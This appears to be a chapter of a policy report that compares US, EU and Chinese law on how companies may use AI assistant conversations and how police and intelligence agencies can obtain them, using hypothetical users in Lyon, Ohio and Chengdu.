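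President Biden responded in 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It requires US signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality, and it set up a two-stage complaints process. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates first, and the complainant can then appeal to the new Data Protection Review Court, a panel inside the Justice Department whose judges come from outside the government. In July 2023 the European Commission accepted these safeguards and approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets American companies receive Europeans' data if they commit to its rules.

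Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision. He argued that the review court depended on the executive and that agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025. It noted that the Attorney General can dismiss the review court's judges only for cause, and held that judicial review after bulk collection was enough. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The appeal did not suspend the Framework.

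The Framework's supporters can also note that ODNI still listed the order's protections in April 2026 and reported PCLOB's finding that agencies had updated their rules to match. Complainants do not have to prove that anyone spied on them, a requirement that had defeated many lawsuits in American courts.

The main weakness of these safeguards is that a president could easily undo them. They rest on an executive order, which any president can revoke, and on a regulation from the Attorney General. PCLOB, which the Commission had counted on for oversight, lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its Democratic members. It had only one member when its staff published their section 702 report. The General Court judged the Framework on the facts as of July 2023, so it did not consider the loss of the quorum.

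The woman in Lyon could complain to France's data protection authority, which would pass her complaint to the US. She would eventually receive a standard reply, worded so that she could not tell whether the agencies had ever collected her chats or had broken the rules.

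## European Union law on company use and police access

The GDPR limits how an assistant company may use the chats of the woman in Lyon for its own purposes, even if no government asks for them. Since August 2026, a separate EU regulation has let judges and prosecutors in one member state order a company in another to hand over chats.

### How the GDPR applies to a chat about a diagnosis

The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. When a user asks an AI assistant whether her insurance still covers her diabetes treatment, the company can rely on its contract with her, because it has to process the question to answer it. The contract is harder to use as a justification for training a future model on the question. Most companies train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, so they can't easily rely on consent, which has to be an active choice.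 They usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The company must then show that it needs the data for a lawful aim and that the user's rights do not outweigh that aim, and the user can object.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, adopted the first Europe-wide framework on AI training in December 2024, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The board accepted that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training. It did not analyse the rules on sensitive data or on reusing data for a new purpose, which matter most for a private chat about an illness.

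Purpose limitation bars a company from reusing data in ways incompatible with the reason it collected the data. The woman uploaded her insurer's letter to find out whether she was covered. Whether training on it is compatible with that purpose depends on what she would expect, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards the company applies. Christakis found that companies' settings often mix purposes. In at least two of the five services he studied, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down click can override a user's training opt-out for the whole conversation. A user who clicks to say that an answer helped probably hasn't decided to let the company train on her diagnosis.

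Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. The exception that best fits a consumer chatbot is explicit consent, but typing a diagnosis into a chat box does not obviously amount to that. The company's best argument is that the user volunteered the information, but she did so to get an answer, which is weak evidence that she agreed to its use in training. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without being able to separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. Default training on consumer chats therefore looks more vulnerable under Article 9 than under any other GDPR rule. Removing identifying details before training helps the company only if nobody can reasonably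 trace the result back to the user.

Of the five services, only Google's Gemini warns users in its interface not to enter confidential information. Christakis cites the EDPB's view that such warnings are not enough, because they risk shifting responsibility onto users while the product still encourages them to confide in it.

The woman can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 and for its deletion under Article 17, and the company must normally respond within a month. EU law treats assessments of a person as her personal data, so the copy should include her memory entries as well as the chats she can see, and probably a safety classifier's score too.

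A user's right to deletion is harder to enforce once a company has separated her chat from her account, as Google does with chats that its reviewers have read. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can't tell which data is hers generally doesn't have to find it unless she supplies details that identify it. The company would have more difficulty claiming that it can't tell if the chat included a photographed letter that still showed her name.

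The GDPR also protects people who have never used the assistant, such as a diabetic woman whose sister names her in a chat. The sister doesn't break the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities, but the company is not exempt. It now holds health data about a woman who hasn't consented, and her sister can't give explicit consent for her. Article 14 would normally require the company to inform her, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company could plausibly use that exception if it can't tell which person of that name the sister means. The woman could demand deletion, but she would first have to suspect that the chat existed.

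### Italy's fine and the Rome judgment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has taken the most prominent action against an assistant company. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It conditionally lifted the ban in April, and within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check.

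In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* quotes the Garante's finding that OpenAI had used people's data for training "without having an adequate legal basis". ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the other alleged violations: inadequate privacy information, no age verification, failure to report the March 2023 data breach, and failure to run an earlier campaign that the Garante had ordered.

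OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled both the fine and the campaign. The court published its reasons in May. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante had no authority to decide the case.

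Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised as its European establishment on 15 February 2024. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by then. The court disagreed, because this would require judges to examine the merits of a case just to decide which authority could handle it. It followed a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante made its decision in November 2024, about nine months after the Irish recognition, so under that rule the case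 had already moved to Ireland.

As a result, no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the GDPR. The Irish commission can now take up the question. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also investigated ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision on its launch period. The Garante, which also banned DeepSeek, fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025.

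Ireland's Data Protection Commission has changed what companies do without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it resumed almost a year later with better notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the commission asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned public posts, so neither settles whether a company may train on a diagnosis someone typed into a private chat.

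Critics doubt that Ireland will settle it soon. The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, says the commission has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies. Much of the rest is under appeal, so the figure is better evidence of how long companies can delay payment than of any reluctance to punish them.

### Which changes to the GDPR are law

By mid-November 2026, the EU had adopted none of the main changes to the GDPR that the European Commission had proposed a year earlier in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026 only on the part that amends the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems. The GDPR part remained much more contested.

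Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* of the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. A 17 November article listed in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection by the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described them as planned changes.

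The Commission's proposal would confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in training material after a company has tried to remove it. For the woman in Lyon, this could legalise the use that is now hardest to defend. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council also wants to make AI training easier, but would keep the present definition of personal data. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) quotes Ireland's trade minister as saying that the text maintains "high standards for data privacy".

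In late 2025, the EU adopted a law that sets deadlines for cross-border GDPR investigations. It applies from April 2027 and may speed up cases like OpenAI's, but it does not change what companies may do with chats.

### How a European Production Order works

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area. Under the policy OpenAI adopted in January 2026, police from outside Ireland generally had to go through government channels to obtain those users' data. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), the e-Evidence Regulation, has offered a faster route since 18 August 2026. An authority in one member state can send a European Production Order directly to a company's establishment or legal representative in another, wherever the company stores the data. Ireland takes part in the regulation, but Denmark does not.

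The requirements depend on the type of data.

| Data | Who can order it | For which offences | Must the other state be notified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, email, payment details | Judge or prosecutor | Any | No |
| IP addresses, only to identify a user | Judge or prosecutor | Any | No |
| Other usage records, such as login times | Judge | Maximum sentence of at least three years, or a listed offence | Yes, with one exception |
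| Conversation content | Judge | Maximum sentence of at least three years, or a listed offence | Yes, with one exception |

Police can draft any of these orders, but the right judge or prosecutor must approve it. The listed offences are terrorism and, where the offender used a computer system, certain kinds of payment fraud, child sexual abuse and hacking. The three-year threshold is for the maximum sentence the law allows, not the sentence a court is likely to impose. Simple theft carries up to three years in France, so the threshold excludes only fairly minor crimes.

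Suppose an investigating judge in Lyon is pursuing a man who sells medicines without prescriptions, and wants to order OpenAI Ireland to hand over the woman's chats as evidence. The order must concern a specific offence that has already taken place, the judge must consider it necessary and proportionate, and French law must allow a similar order within France. The judge then sends the company a certificate that names the account, the type of data and the legal provisions. The certificate omits the summary of the case and the judge's reasons for finding the order proportionate, so the company has little basis for questioning either.

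OpenAI Ireland has ten days to send the chats. The judge doesn't have to notify the Irish authorities, because the offence took place in France and the woman lives there. This exception will probably cover a large share of ordinary cases.

If a German judge wanted her chats for a case against a dealer in Cologne, the judge would have to notify Ireland, because the woman does not live in Germany. France would receive no notification, although she lives there. The Irish authority would have ten days to object, and the company would have to wait for that period to end unless Ireland cleared the order sooner. Ireland could refuse on four grounds:

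- Irish rules on legal privilege, other immunities or press freedom protect the data.
- In exceptional circumstances, the order would clearly breach a fundamental right.
- A court has already finally tried the person for the same offence.
- The conduct is not a crime in Ireland. This ground does not apply to a list of serious offences that carry at least three years in the ordering state.

In an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, the company must send the data within eight hours. Ireland then has 96 hours to object, and if it does, the German authorities must delete the data or restrict its use. These rules do not cover a company that contacts the police on its own initiative, as one did before an armed police call-out in Strasbourg.

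As in the United States, an authority can also order a company to preserve data. The order lasts 60 days, with a possible extension of 30, and a prosecutor can issue it for any offence. The Regulation covers only data that the company still holds when an order arrives. It does not allow live interception or require a company to decrypt anything.

A company that ignores an order can face a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can point out errors in the certificate, or object that legal privilege protects the data. It can't resist enforcement by arguing that the order breaches the user's fundamental rights, because the Regulation leaves that judgment to the authorities.

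A company can also object that complying with an order would break another country's law. The Stored Communications Act may be such a law, and ZwillGen's *EU e-Evidence* (2026) advises American providers to check each order for a conflict. An objection suspends the order while a court in the ordering state weighs the two countries' interests. If the suspect, user and offence were all French, a French court would probably uphold the order, leaving the company at legal risk in the United States. The EU and the US were still negotiating an agreement on electronic evidence in summer 2026.

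The French authorities must tell the woman about the order without undue delay, but may wait if telling her would harm the investigation. The Regulation also requires companies to keep certificates confidential, so OpenAI may be unable to notify her first, as it normally would.

A European version of the reverse prompt warrant looks difficult under these rules. An order for content must name a user or another unique identifier, such as an account name, and an order for everyone who asked how to buy insulin without a prescription would have no account to name. The Regulation makes an exception for orders whose only purpose is to identify a user, but the exception covers IP addresses and similar connection data, not searches through everyone's prompts.

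### Whether a chatbot counts as a service provider

The Regulation binds only certain kinds of provider, including electronic communications services such as email and messaging. An assistant probably isn't one, because the user is not writing to another person. The Regulation also covers online services that let their users communicate with each other. Ordinary chats with an assistant don't meet that test, but group chats, which ChatGPT introduced in late 2025, arguably do.

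Most assistants would have to fit the last category, services that store or otherwise process data on users' behalf, where storage is "a defining component" of the service. The Regulation's introductory text excludes services whose users can communicate only with the provider, or in which storage is not essential. It gives online legal and accounting advice as examples. A company could argue that its chatbot resembles an online adviser, since people come for answers and a temporary chat provides them without saving a history.

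Prosecutors have a better argument for ordinary consumer accounts. ChatGPT keeps a history, files and memories for each user, and many users return to old chats as they would to saved documents. The introductory text also defines processing as using computing power to produce or alter data, which describes what a chatbot does with a prompt. I would expect

 courts to side with the prosecutors on accounts with a saved history, and to find temporary chats a closer question.

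In *Are Your A.I. Chats Confidential?*, the Polish lawyer Robert Nogacki (2026) assumes that the rules cover AI companies and writes that prosecutors now have a direct route to chatbot logs. No court has publicly ruled on whether the rules cover these companies. A company that believes it is not covered can object when the ordering state asks for enforcement, because an authority may refuse to enforce an order against a service outside the Regulation. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*, note that nobody tells companies in advance whether they are covered. A company may first learn that an authority considers it covered when an order arrives.

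For a work account, the employer usually decides how the data is used. An authority may then send the order to the assistant company only if it can't identify the employer, or if approaching the employer might harm the investigation.

### The first months of e-Evidence

No public report describes a European Production Order sent to an AI assistant company. Member states must send the Commission the first official statistics, covering 2026, by the end of March 2027. These will count orders by type of data and by addressee, so they may show whether AI assistant companies have received any.

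ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports estimates that more than 600 providers could choose to receive orders in Ireland, and that the orders could number in the hundreds of thousands. These forecasts cover all online services, and AI assistants may account for only a small share.

In summer 2026 many member states had still not passed the national laws the system required, and as of 11 August every state was relying on the Commission's software because none had built its own. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues* (2026) reported in February that the EU's criminal justice agency had already found problems with notifications and deadlines. Companies have to comply in the meantime.

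### National police and intelligence powers

The e-Evidence Regulation does not limit what police can demand from a company in their own country. Irish police can seek chats from OpenAI Ireland under Irish law, and OpenAI says it requires an order authorised by a judge. The GDPR allows a company to disclose personal data to meet a legal obligation. Once police have the chats, a separate EU directive on police data applies instead of the GDPR and gives the people concerned weaker rights.

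National rules can differ. Nogacki explains that Polish law treats a chat log as data held by a third party, which a prosecutor can demand under the ordinary rules for seizing objects and electronic records. Polish law protects professional secrets, such as those a client shares with a lawyer, but this doesn't cover a chat with a machine because no lawyer is involved. A Polish patient who uses a Warsaw company's health app could have less protection than one who uses ChatGPT, because a Polish prosecutor needs a judge's approval to obtain content from Dublin through e-Evidence.

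EU law has even less control over intelligence agencies. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the GDPR does not apply to activities outside EU law. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that laws forcing telecoms companies to pass data to intelligence agencies must still meet EU standards. The same reasoning would probably protect the woman in Lyon if French law forced an assistant company to hand over chats in bulk. If an agency collected the data itself, without ordering a company to hand it over, she would depend on French law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Commission reviewed American agencies' powers before it approved the Data Privacy Framework, but it conducts no equivalent review of member states' own agencies.

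## Chinese law and assistants run from China

China's police and intelligence agencies can demand conversations that a company stores in China, and the laws that give them this power don't require a judge's approval. Chinese law also restricts what companies may do with these conversations, in some ways more tightly than the GDPR does. These rules affect people outside China too, because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies offer their assistants abroad.

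### What the access laws require

Suppose a woman in Chengdu with type 2 diabetes asks Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, how to buy medicine without a prescription. Police are investigating a man who may have sold it to her, and they want her chats. Three laws require ByteDance to help the authorities.

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help. These agencies are the state security bodies, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence, so an ordinary police detective could not use this law. The law does not specify any approval for requests for help, but officers need approval to inspect or take files, and technical surveillance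 requires "strict approval procedures". China amended the law in 2018, and Du and Yu's (2020) summary of the amended version includes the same power to require help.

The Cybersecurity Law is more useful to the detective because it requires network operators, which include any company providing a service over a network, to give police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" in protecting national security and investigating crimes. This duty was in Article 28 until 1 January 2026, when amendments described in the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) renumbered much of the law and moved it to Article 30. The law doesn't define technical support or specify who must approve a request. China's Counter-Terrorism Law explicitly lists decryption among the forms of help that companies must give in terrorism cases.

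Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires police and state security agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" when they need data for national security or a criminal investigation, and it requires companies to cooperate (DigiChina translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Other state rules set those procedures. Under Ministry of Public Security rules from 2019, the head of the department handling the case can approve a demand for electronic data, a decision that a judge would make in Ohio.

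| Provision | Who may ask | Approval | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | State security, police intelligence and military intelligence | None named for requests for help | For obstruction, a warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police and state security | None named | No fine refers to this article |
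| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security | "Strict approval procedures" set elsewhere | 50,000–500,000 yuan for the company, 10,000–100,000 yuan for responsible staff |

The entry on Cybersecurity Law penalties is based on *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the amended text by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The gap probably makes little difference, since police who want data can use Article 35 of the Data Security Law and its fines. Those fines, about 7,000 to 74,000 dollars, are small for a company like ByteDance, but the authorities also license and inspect its products and can order it to suspend them.

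The woman in Chengdu would have few ways to challenge the demand. The National Intelligence Law lets anyone complain about an agency that exceeds its powers, and the authorities who receive the complaint must investigate and report back. But those authorities are part of the same state, and she would first have to learn that someone had read her chats. Chinese courts don't accept administrative lawsuits over investigative steps that the Criminal Procedure Law authorises. The trade policy analyst Nigel Cory emphasises this lack of recourse in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), where he argues that China has no independent judiciary able to limit the state's access to data, and no transparency rule that would reveal when access happens.

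A draft of China's network data regulations also included a provision that government agencies may request data from technology platforms. The final version, in force since January 2025, leaves this out, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The police lost no power as a result, because the three older laws still apply.

### Requests from foreign police

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese authorities' approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about 735,000 dollars) and can lose its business licence. The rule covers all data, however trivial. Cory cites the law firm Jones Day, which observed that the law doesn't specify how to get approval.

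If the woman in Ohio had asked DeepSeek about buying medicine, a local detective with a valid warrant would probably have trouble getting her chats from the company. Prosecutors would have to ask Beijing for help, which could take a long time and might fail. Her chats would be harder for American police to get than ChatGPT logs, but easier for Chinese agencies. A medicine buyer in Ohio has more reason to worry about the local police than about Beijing, but the opposite is true of a Chinese dissident living there.

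### The dispute over Article 7

Western governments most often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law when they warn about Chinese technology. Read broadly, it obliges every Chinese company to hand over whatever intelligence agencies request, wherever the data is. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) argued soon after the law's adoption that it imposes "ill-defined and open-ended" security obligations. In December 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security told American businesses that Chinese firms running data centres, in China or abroad, could have to share data secretly even where local law forbids it.

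Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, doubts that Article 7 was ever meant to make people gather or share information. He notes that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, since the law punishes obstructing intelligence work but not failing to volunteer help. The article also requires help only "in accordance with law", so limits in other statutes, including those on personal data, could apply. Under Article 11, agencies should collect information about harm to China's national security or interests by foreign groups or those colluding with them, and a question about insulin would fall well outside that.

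Gu Bin, a law professor in Beijing, has made the related argument in the *Financial Times* that intelligence work under the National Intelligence Law must be defensive. *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (The Diplomat, 2019) treats this as a defence of the Party for foreign readers, and describes the violent history of campaigns that asked ordinary Chinese citizens to protect the state from vaguely defined threats.

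Daum's interpretation of the text of Article 7 seems stronger. The article reads more like a statement of civic duty than an order to produce records, and the phrase "in accordance with law" must have some effect. But the broad reading also rests on Article 14, which lets agencies require help, and officials might well call a company's refusal obstruction. Daum himself accepts that a company would struggle to resist a direct request.

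The dispute changes little for conversations stored in China, because Article 35 of the Data Security Law already obliges the company to cooperate. It matters more when a Chinese company keeps foreign users' chats in Singapore or Frankfurt. Lawyers advising the telecoms company Huawei argued in 2018 that the intelligence law does not bind its subsidiaries and employees outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded a year later that it might bind such subsidiaries, though the firm worked from an English version of the law. In practice, an agency could pressure the parent company, whose managers live in China, without settling the legal question.

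Foreign companies with staff in China are also exposed. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese law may compel Chinese nationals working in China for American firms to assist intelligence efforts.

### How much use is documented

None of this shows how often Chinese agencies read conversations with AI assistants. Cory found that none of the major Chinese platform companies operating in Southeast Asia publishes a report on government requests. Chinese law doesn't require one, so there is no equivalent of OpenAI's half-yearly counts. Cory also concedes that public evidence can't settle whether the Chinese state deliberately collects foreign data through its companies or whether the data accumulates as they expand. He thinks the distinction matters less than it seems, because the state has the power to demand the data either way. That is a fair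 reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely an agency is to read a particular user's conversations.

In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. The evidence included private conversations between paying users and the app's characters, and examiners classified thousands of passages as obscene. Officials read these chats even though the users were not on trial.

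There is less evidence about foreigners. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was passing user information to China's surveillance apparatus, but offered no public proof. The claim may be true, since Chinese law would permit such sharing and keep it secret, and American officials may have classified evidence. But those officials also have an interest in discouraging the use of a Chinese competitor, so this unsupported claim deserves less weight than the South Korean findings described below.

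### Rights against companies, and the exceptions for the state

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, resembles the GDPR in many ways. A company must explain what it does with personal data, collect no more than it needs, and let people see, copy, correct and delete their data. Users can sue a company that refuses. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

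The PIPL is stricter than the GDPR in one respect: it has no general "legitimate interests" basis, which most Western assistant companies rely on when they train models on consumers' chats. A Chinese company would normally need consent for such training. Health and financial data count as sensitive, so the company would also need the Chengdu woman's separate consent to use her diagnosis, and one click accepting the terms of service should not be enough. The PIPL covers the handling of personal data within China, so on its wording the woman in Lyon has the same rights against DeepSeek, though she would probably have to enforce them through a Chinese court or regulator.

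The authorities enforce these rules against companies. In 2022 the main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan (1.2 billion dollars) for violations that included illegally collecting personal data. In September 2025 the authorities penalised Dior for sending Chinese customers' data to its French parent without approval, which Cory takes as a sign that enforcement against foreign companies has become stricter. Cory also notes that the CAC is both a Communist Party body and a state regulator, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision is meant to protect consumers or serve a political aim.

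The PIPL also applies to state bodies, but with wide exceptions. They may handle personal data without consent when their legal duties require it. They must stay within their powers, use no more data than necessary and normally notify the person concerned. They need not give notice if another law requires secrecy or if doing so would impede their work, as it almost always would in a criminal investigation. If a state body breaks the rules, its superiors order it to correct the problem and may discipline the staff responsible, while the heavy fines apply to companies.

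The PIPL therefore gives the Chengdu woman real protection if ByteDance wants to sell her diagnosis to an advertiser, but very little if police ask for it. ByteDance doesn't need her consent to meet a legal obligation, so it couldn't refuse by citing the PIPL.

### Identity checks, logs and reports of illegal use

China's rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, also require providers to verify users' real identities. Providers typically do this through a mobile number, which Chinese phone companies register against an identity document. A user can choose any screen name, but the company's account records still lead to her real identity. If Chinese police asked a company who had written particular prompts, as American police had to ask OpenAI about two quoted prompts, they could be more confident of getting a verified identity.

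The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record network operations and security incidents, so they are closer to account records than to conversation content. The requirement doesn't by itself oblige a company to keep every prompt. The 2023 rules on generative AI forbid companies to unlawfully keep input data that could identify a user, or to unlawfully pass input data to others.

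Those same rules require a company that discovers illegal use of its assistant to warn the user, restrict or end the service, keep the records, and report the matter to the authorities. The rules on synthetic content also require companies to review users' inputs and the output, by software or by hand. A company can't easily comply without some form of monitoring. Illegal content in China includes political speech, such as material that "incites subversion of state power".

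It is less clear whether ByteDance would have to report the woman in Chengdu. She asked how to buy medicine without a prescription, which isn't the same as dealing in it, and the rules leave the company to judge what counts as using the service for illegal activity. A company risks punishment if it misses a violation and probably nothing if it reports unnecessarily, so it has a reason to report doubtful cases. In the United States, the company decides for itself whether to report most such conversations.

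### Rules for companion services

Five Chinese government departments issued separate rules for AI companions on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude question-and-answer services, work assistants and customer service bots, and probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

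The rules would therefore not cover a question about the price of insulin, but they would apply if the woman talked every evening to a virtual friend about her fear of going blind. The line may be hard to draw for a general assistant that also offers characters to talk to. A company that adds companion features to an existing product must carry out a safety assessment and file it with the provincial regulator.

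The privacy provisions are fairly strong as written. Article 16 requires providers to protect conversations with measures such as encryption and access controls, and to let users copy and delete their chat history. Providers need separate consent before training on sensitive information in the chats. They may not share conversations with third parties without the user's explicit consent unless the law provides otherwise, an exception that leaves the state's powers intact.

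The safety provisions require more intrusion, because providers must watch for users in danger and collect the details of an emergency contact or guardian. If the woman told her virtual friend that she planned to kill herself, the provider would have to intervene and promptly call that contact, so her husband might learn about her state of mind and the companion. The contact details would also give investigators the name of someone close to her, which an ordinary account might not contain.

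Fines under the companion rules run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, about 1,500 to 30,000 dollars. Conduct that also violates the PIPL or either of the two data laws is still subject to the heavier penalties in those laws.

### What regulators found about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's privacy policy allows the company to share the data it stores in China with public authorities when the law requires. American companies' policies contain similar clauses, so the wording matters less than the law that determines when a company must share data.

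Italy's Garante banned DeepSeek in January 2025 largely because it considered the company's answers to its questions completely insufficient. The regulator had asked what data DeepSeek collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. It did not find that a Chinese agency had read an Italian user's chats.

The Berlin regulator relied on Chinese law more directly. In May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these, and in June the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, without success. It argued that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to personal data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had protection equivalent to the EU's. The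 argument concerned what Chinese agencies may do, again without a documented case of them doing it. If Christakis is right that the GDPR's transfer rules don't apply when users send their data straight to China, the Berlin regulator chose the wrong provisions, though it could raise much the same concern under the GDPR's security rules.

The most specific evidence comes from South Korea, where DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 while the Personal Information Protection Commission investigated. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to several companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience. The commission found that DeepSeek had no need to send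 the prompts and told it to have those already sent destroyed. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending them on 10 April, and the app returned to Korean stores later that month.

In the Korean case, the prompts went to a commercial supplier, not a government agency, so the case doesn't support the broader allegation about Chinese intelligence. But it does show that DeepSeek passed on conversation content without telling its users, which gave a second Chinese company data that the authorities could demand under Article 35. The South Korean regulator also got results that Italy and Berlin had not, at least by DeepSeek's account. Unlike Berlin, South Korea could offer to let the company return to the app stores if it made specific changes.

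### The hosted service and the downloadable model

These concerns apply to DeepSeek's own app, website and API. They don't apply in the same way to models whose weights DeepSeek publishes for download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training and uses to produce an answer.

If the hospital that treats the woman in Lyon runs one of these models on its own servers, the hospital holds any question she asks it, French and EU law apply, and DeepSeek receives nothing. Microsoft and Amazon also offer DeepSeek models on their cloud services. Users of those services would be dealing with an American provider, and the US warrant and intelligence powers described earlier would apply. Anyone who runs a small version on a laptop need not send their questions to any company.

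Model weights are a file of numbers, so they can't send a conversation anywhere by themselves. The software that runs them can, so an operator should check whether it logs prompts or contacts outside servers. A model moved to a server in Lyon may still refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings, because moving it doesn't change what it learned, but the refusal isn't evidence that the prompt has reached China.

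Users often can't tell from an app's label who runs the model or where. A health app "powered by DeepSeek" might run the weights on a server in Paris or send every question to China through DeepSeek's API. Conversely, a model from an American or European developer can run on a Chinese company's cloud. The app's privacy policy should list the company that operates the server and anyone else who receives the prompt.

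## When the company contacts the police itself

In a police referral, the company identifies a user by its own criteria and reports the conversation without being asked, whereas police who serve a warrant already suspect someone and are seeking evidence. American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can mostly choose whether to make referrals.

### From a message to a criminal charge

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides a referral into five stages: the conversation, automated detection, human review, the report to the police, and the use of the conversation in a prosecution. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida case that went through all five in a few days.

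On 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had got a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software, which looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content, passed her messages to human reviewers because of their severity. The reviewers reported them to law enforcement, and deputies arrested the woman at her home. As of 30 September she faced a felony charge of threatening a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The sheriff said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

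The reader of her conversation and the purpose of reading it both change. At first, the company processes her words only to produce a reply. Then software searches them for signs of danger, and an employee reads them to decide whether to call the police. The police may receive her account records as well as the conversation. By the time a prosecutor uses the conversation, the aim has shifted from preventing a shooting to punishing her. Cheon and colleagues argue that each change needs its own justification, so a good reason to warn the sheriff may not justify prosecuting her for what she typed.

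It is also unclear whether typing to a machine counts as making a threat. Florida's law covers a threat sent in a way that lets another person view it. A defence lawyer could argue that the user wasn't writing for anyone to read, and a prosecutor could answer that Anthropic's staff may read any flagged chat. Cheon and colleagues want to require a judge's approval before a referred conversation can be used to punish the user for the conversation itself. They take the idea from a US law that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients.

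### What US law permits and what it requires

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act (SCA) generally forbids providers from voluntarily giving the government their customers' content. The main exception for referrals lets a company disclose content if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The company may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency. A parallel clause allows emergency disclosure of account records. No judge reviews the decision first, and a company that stays silent does not violate the section.

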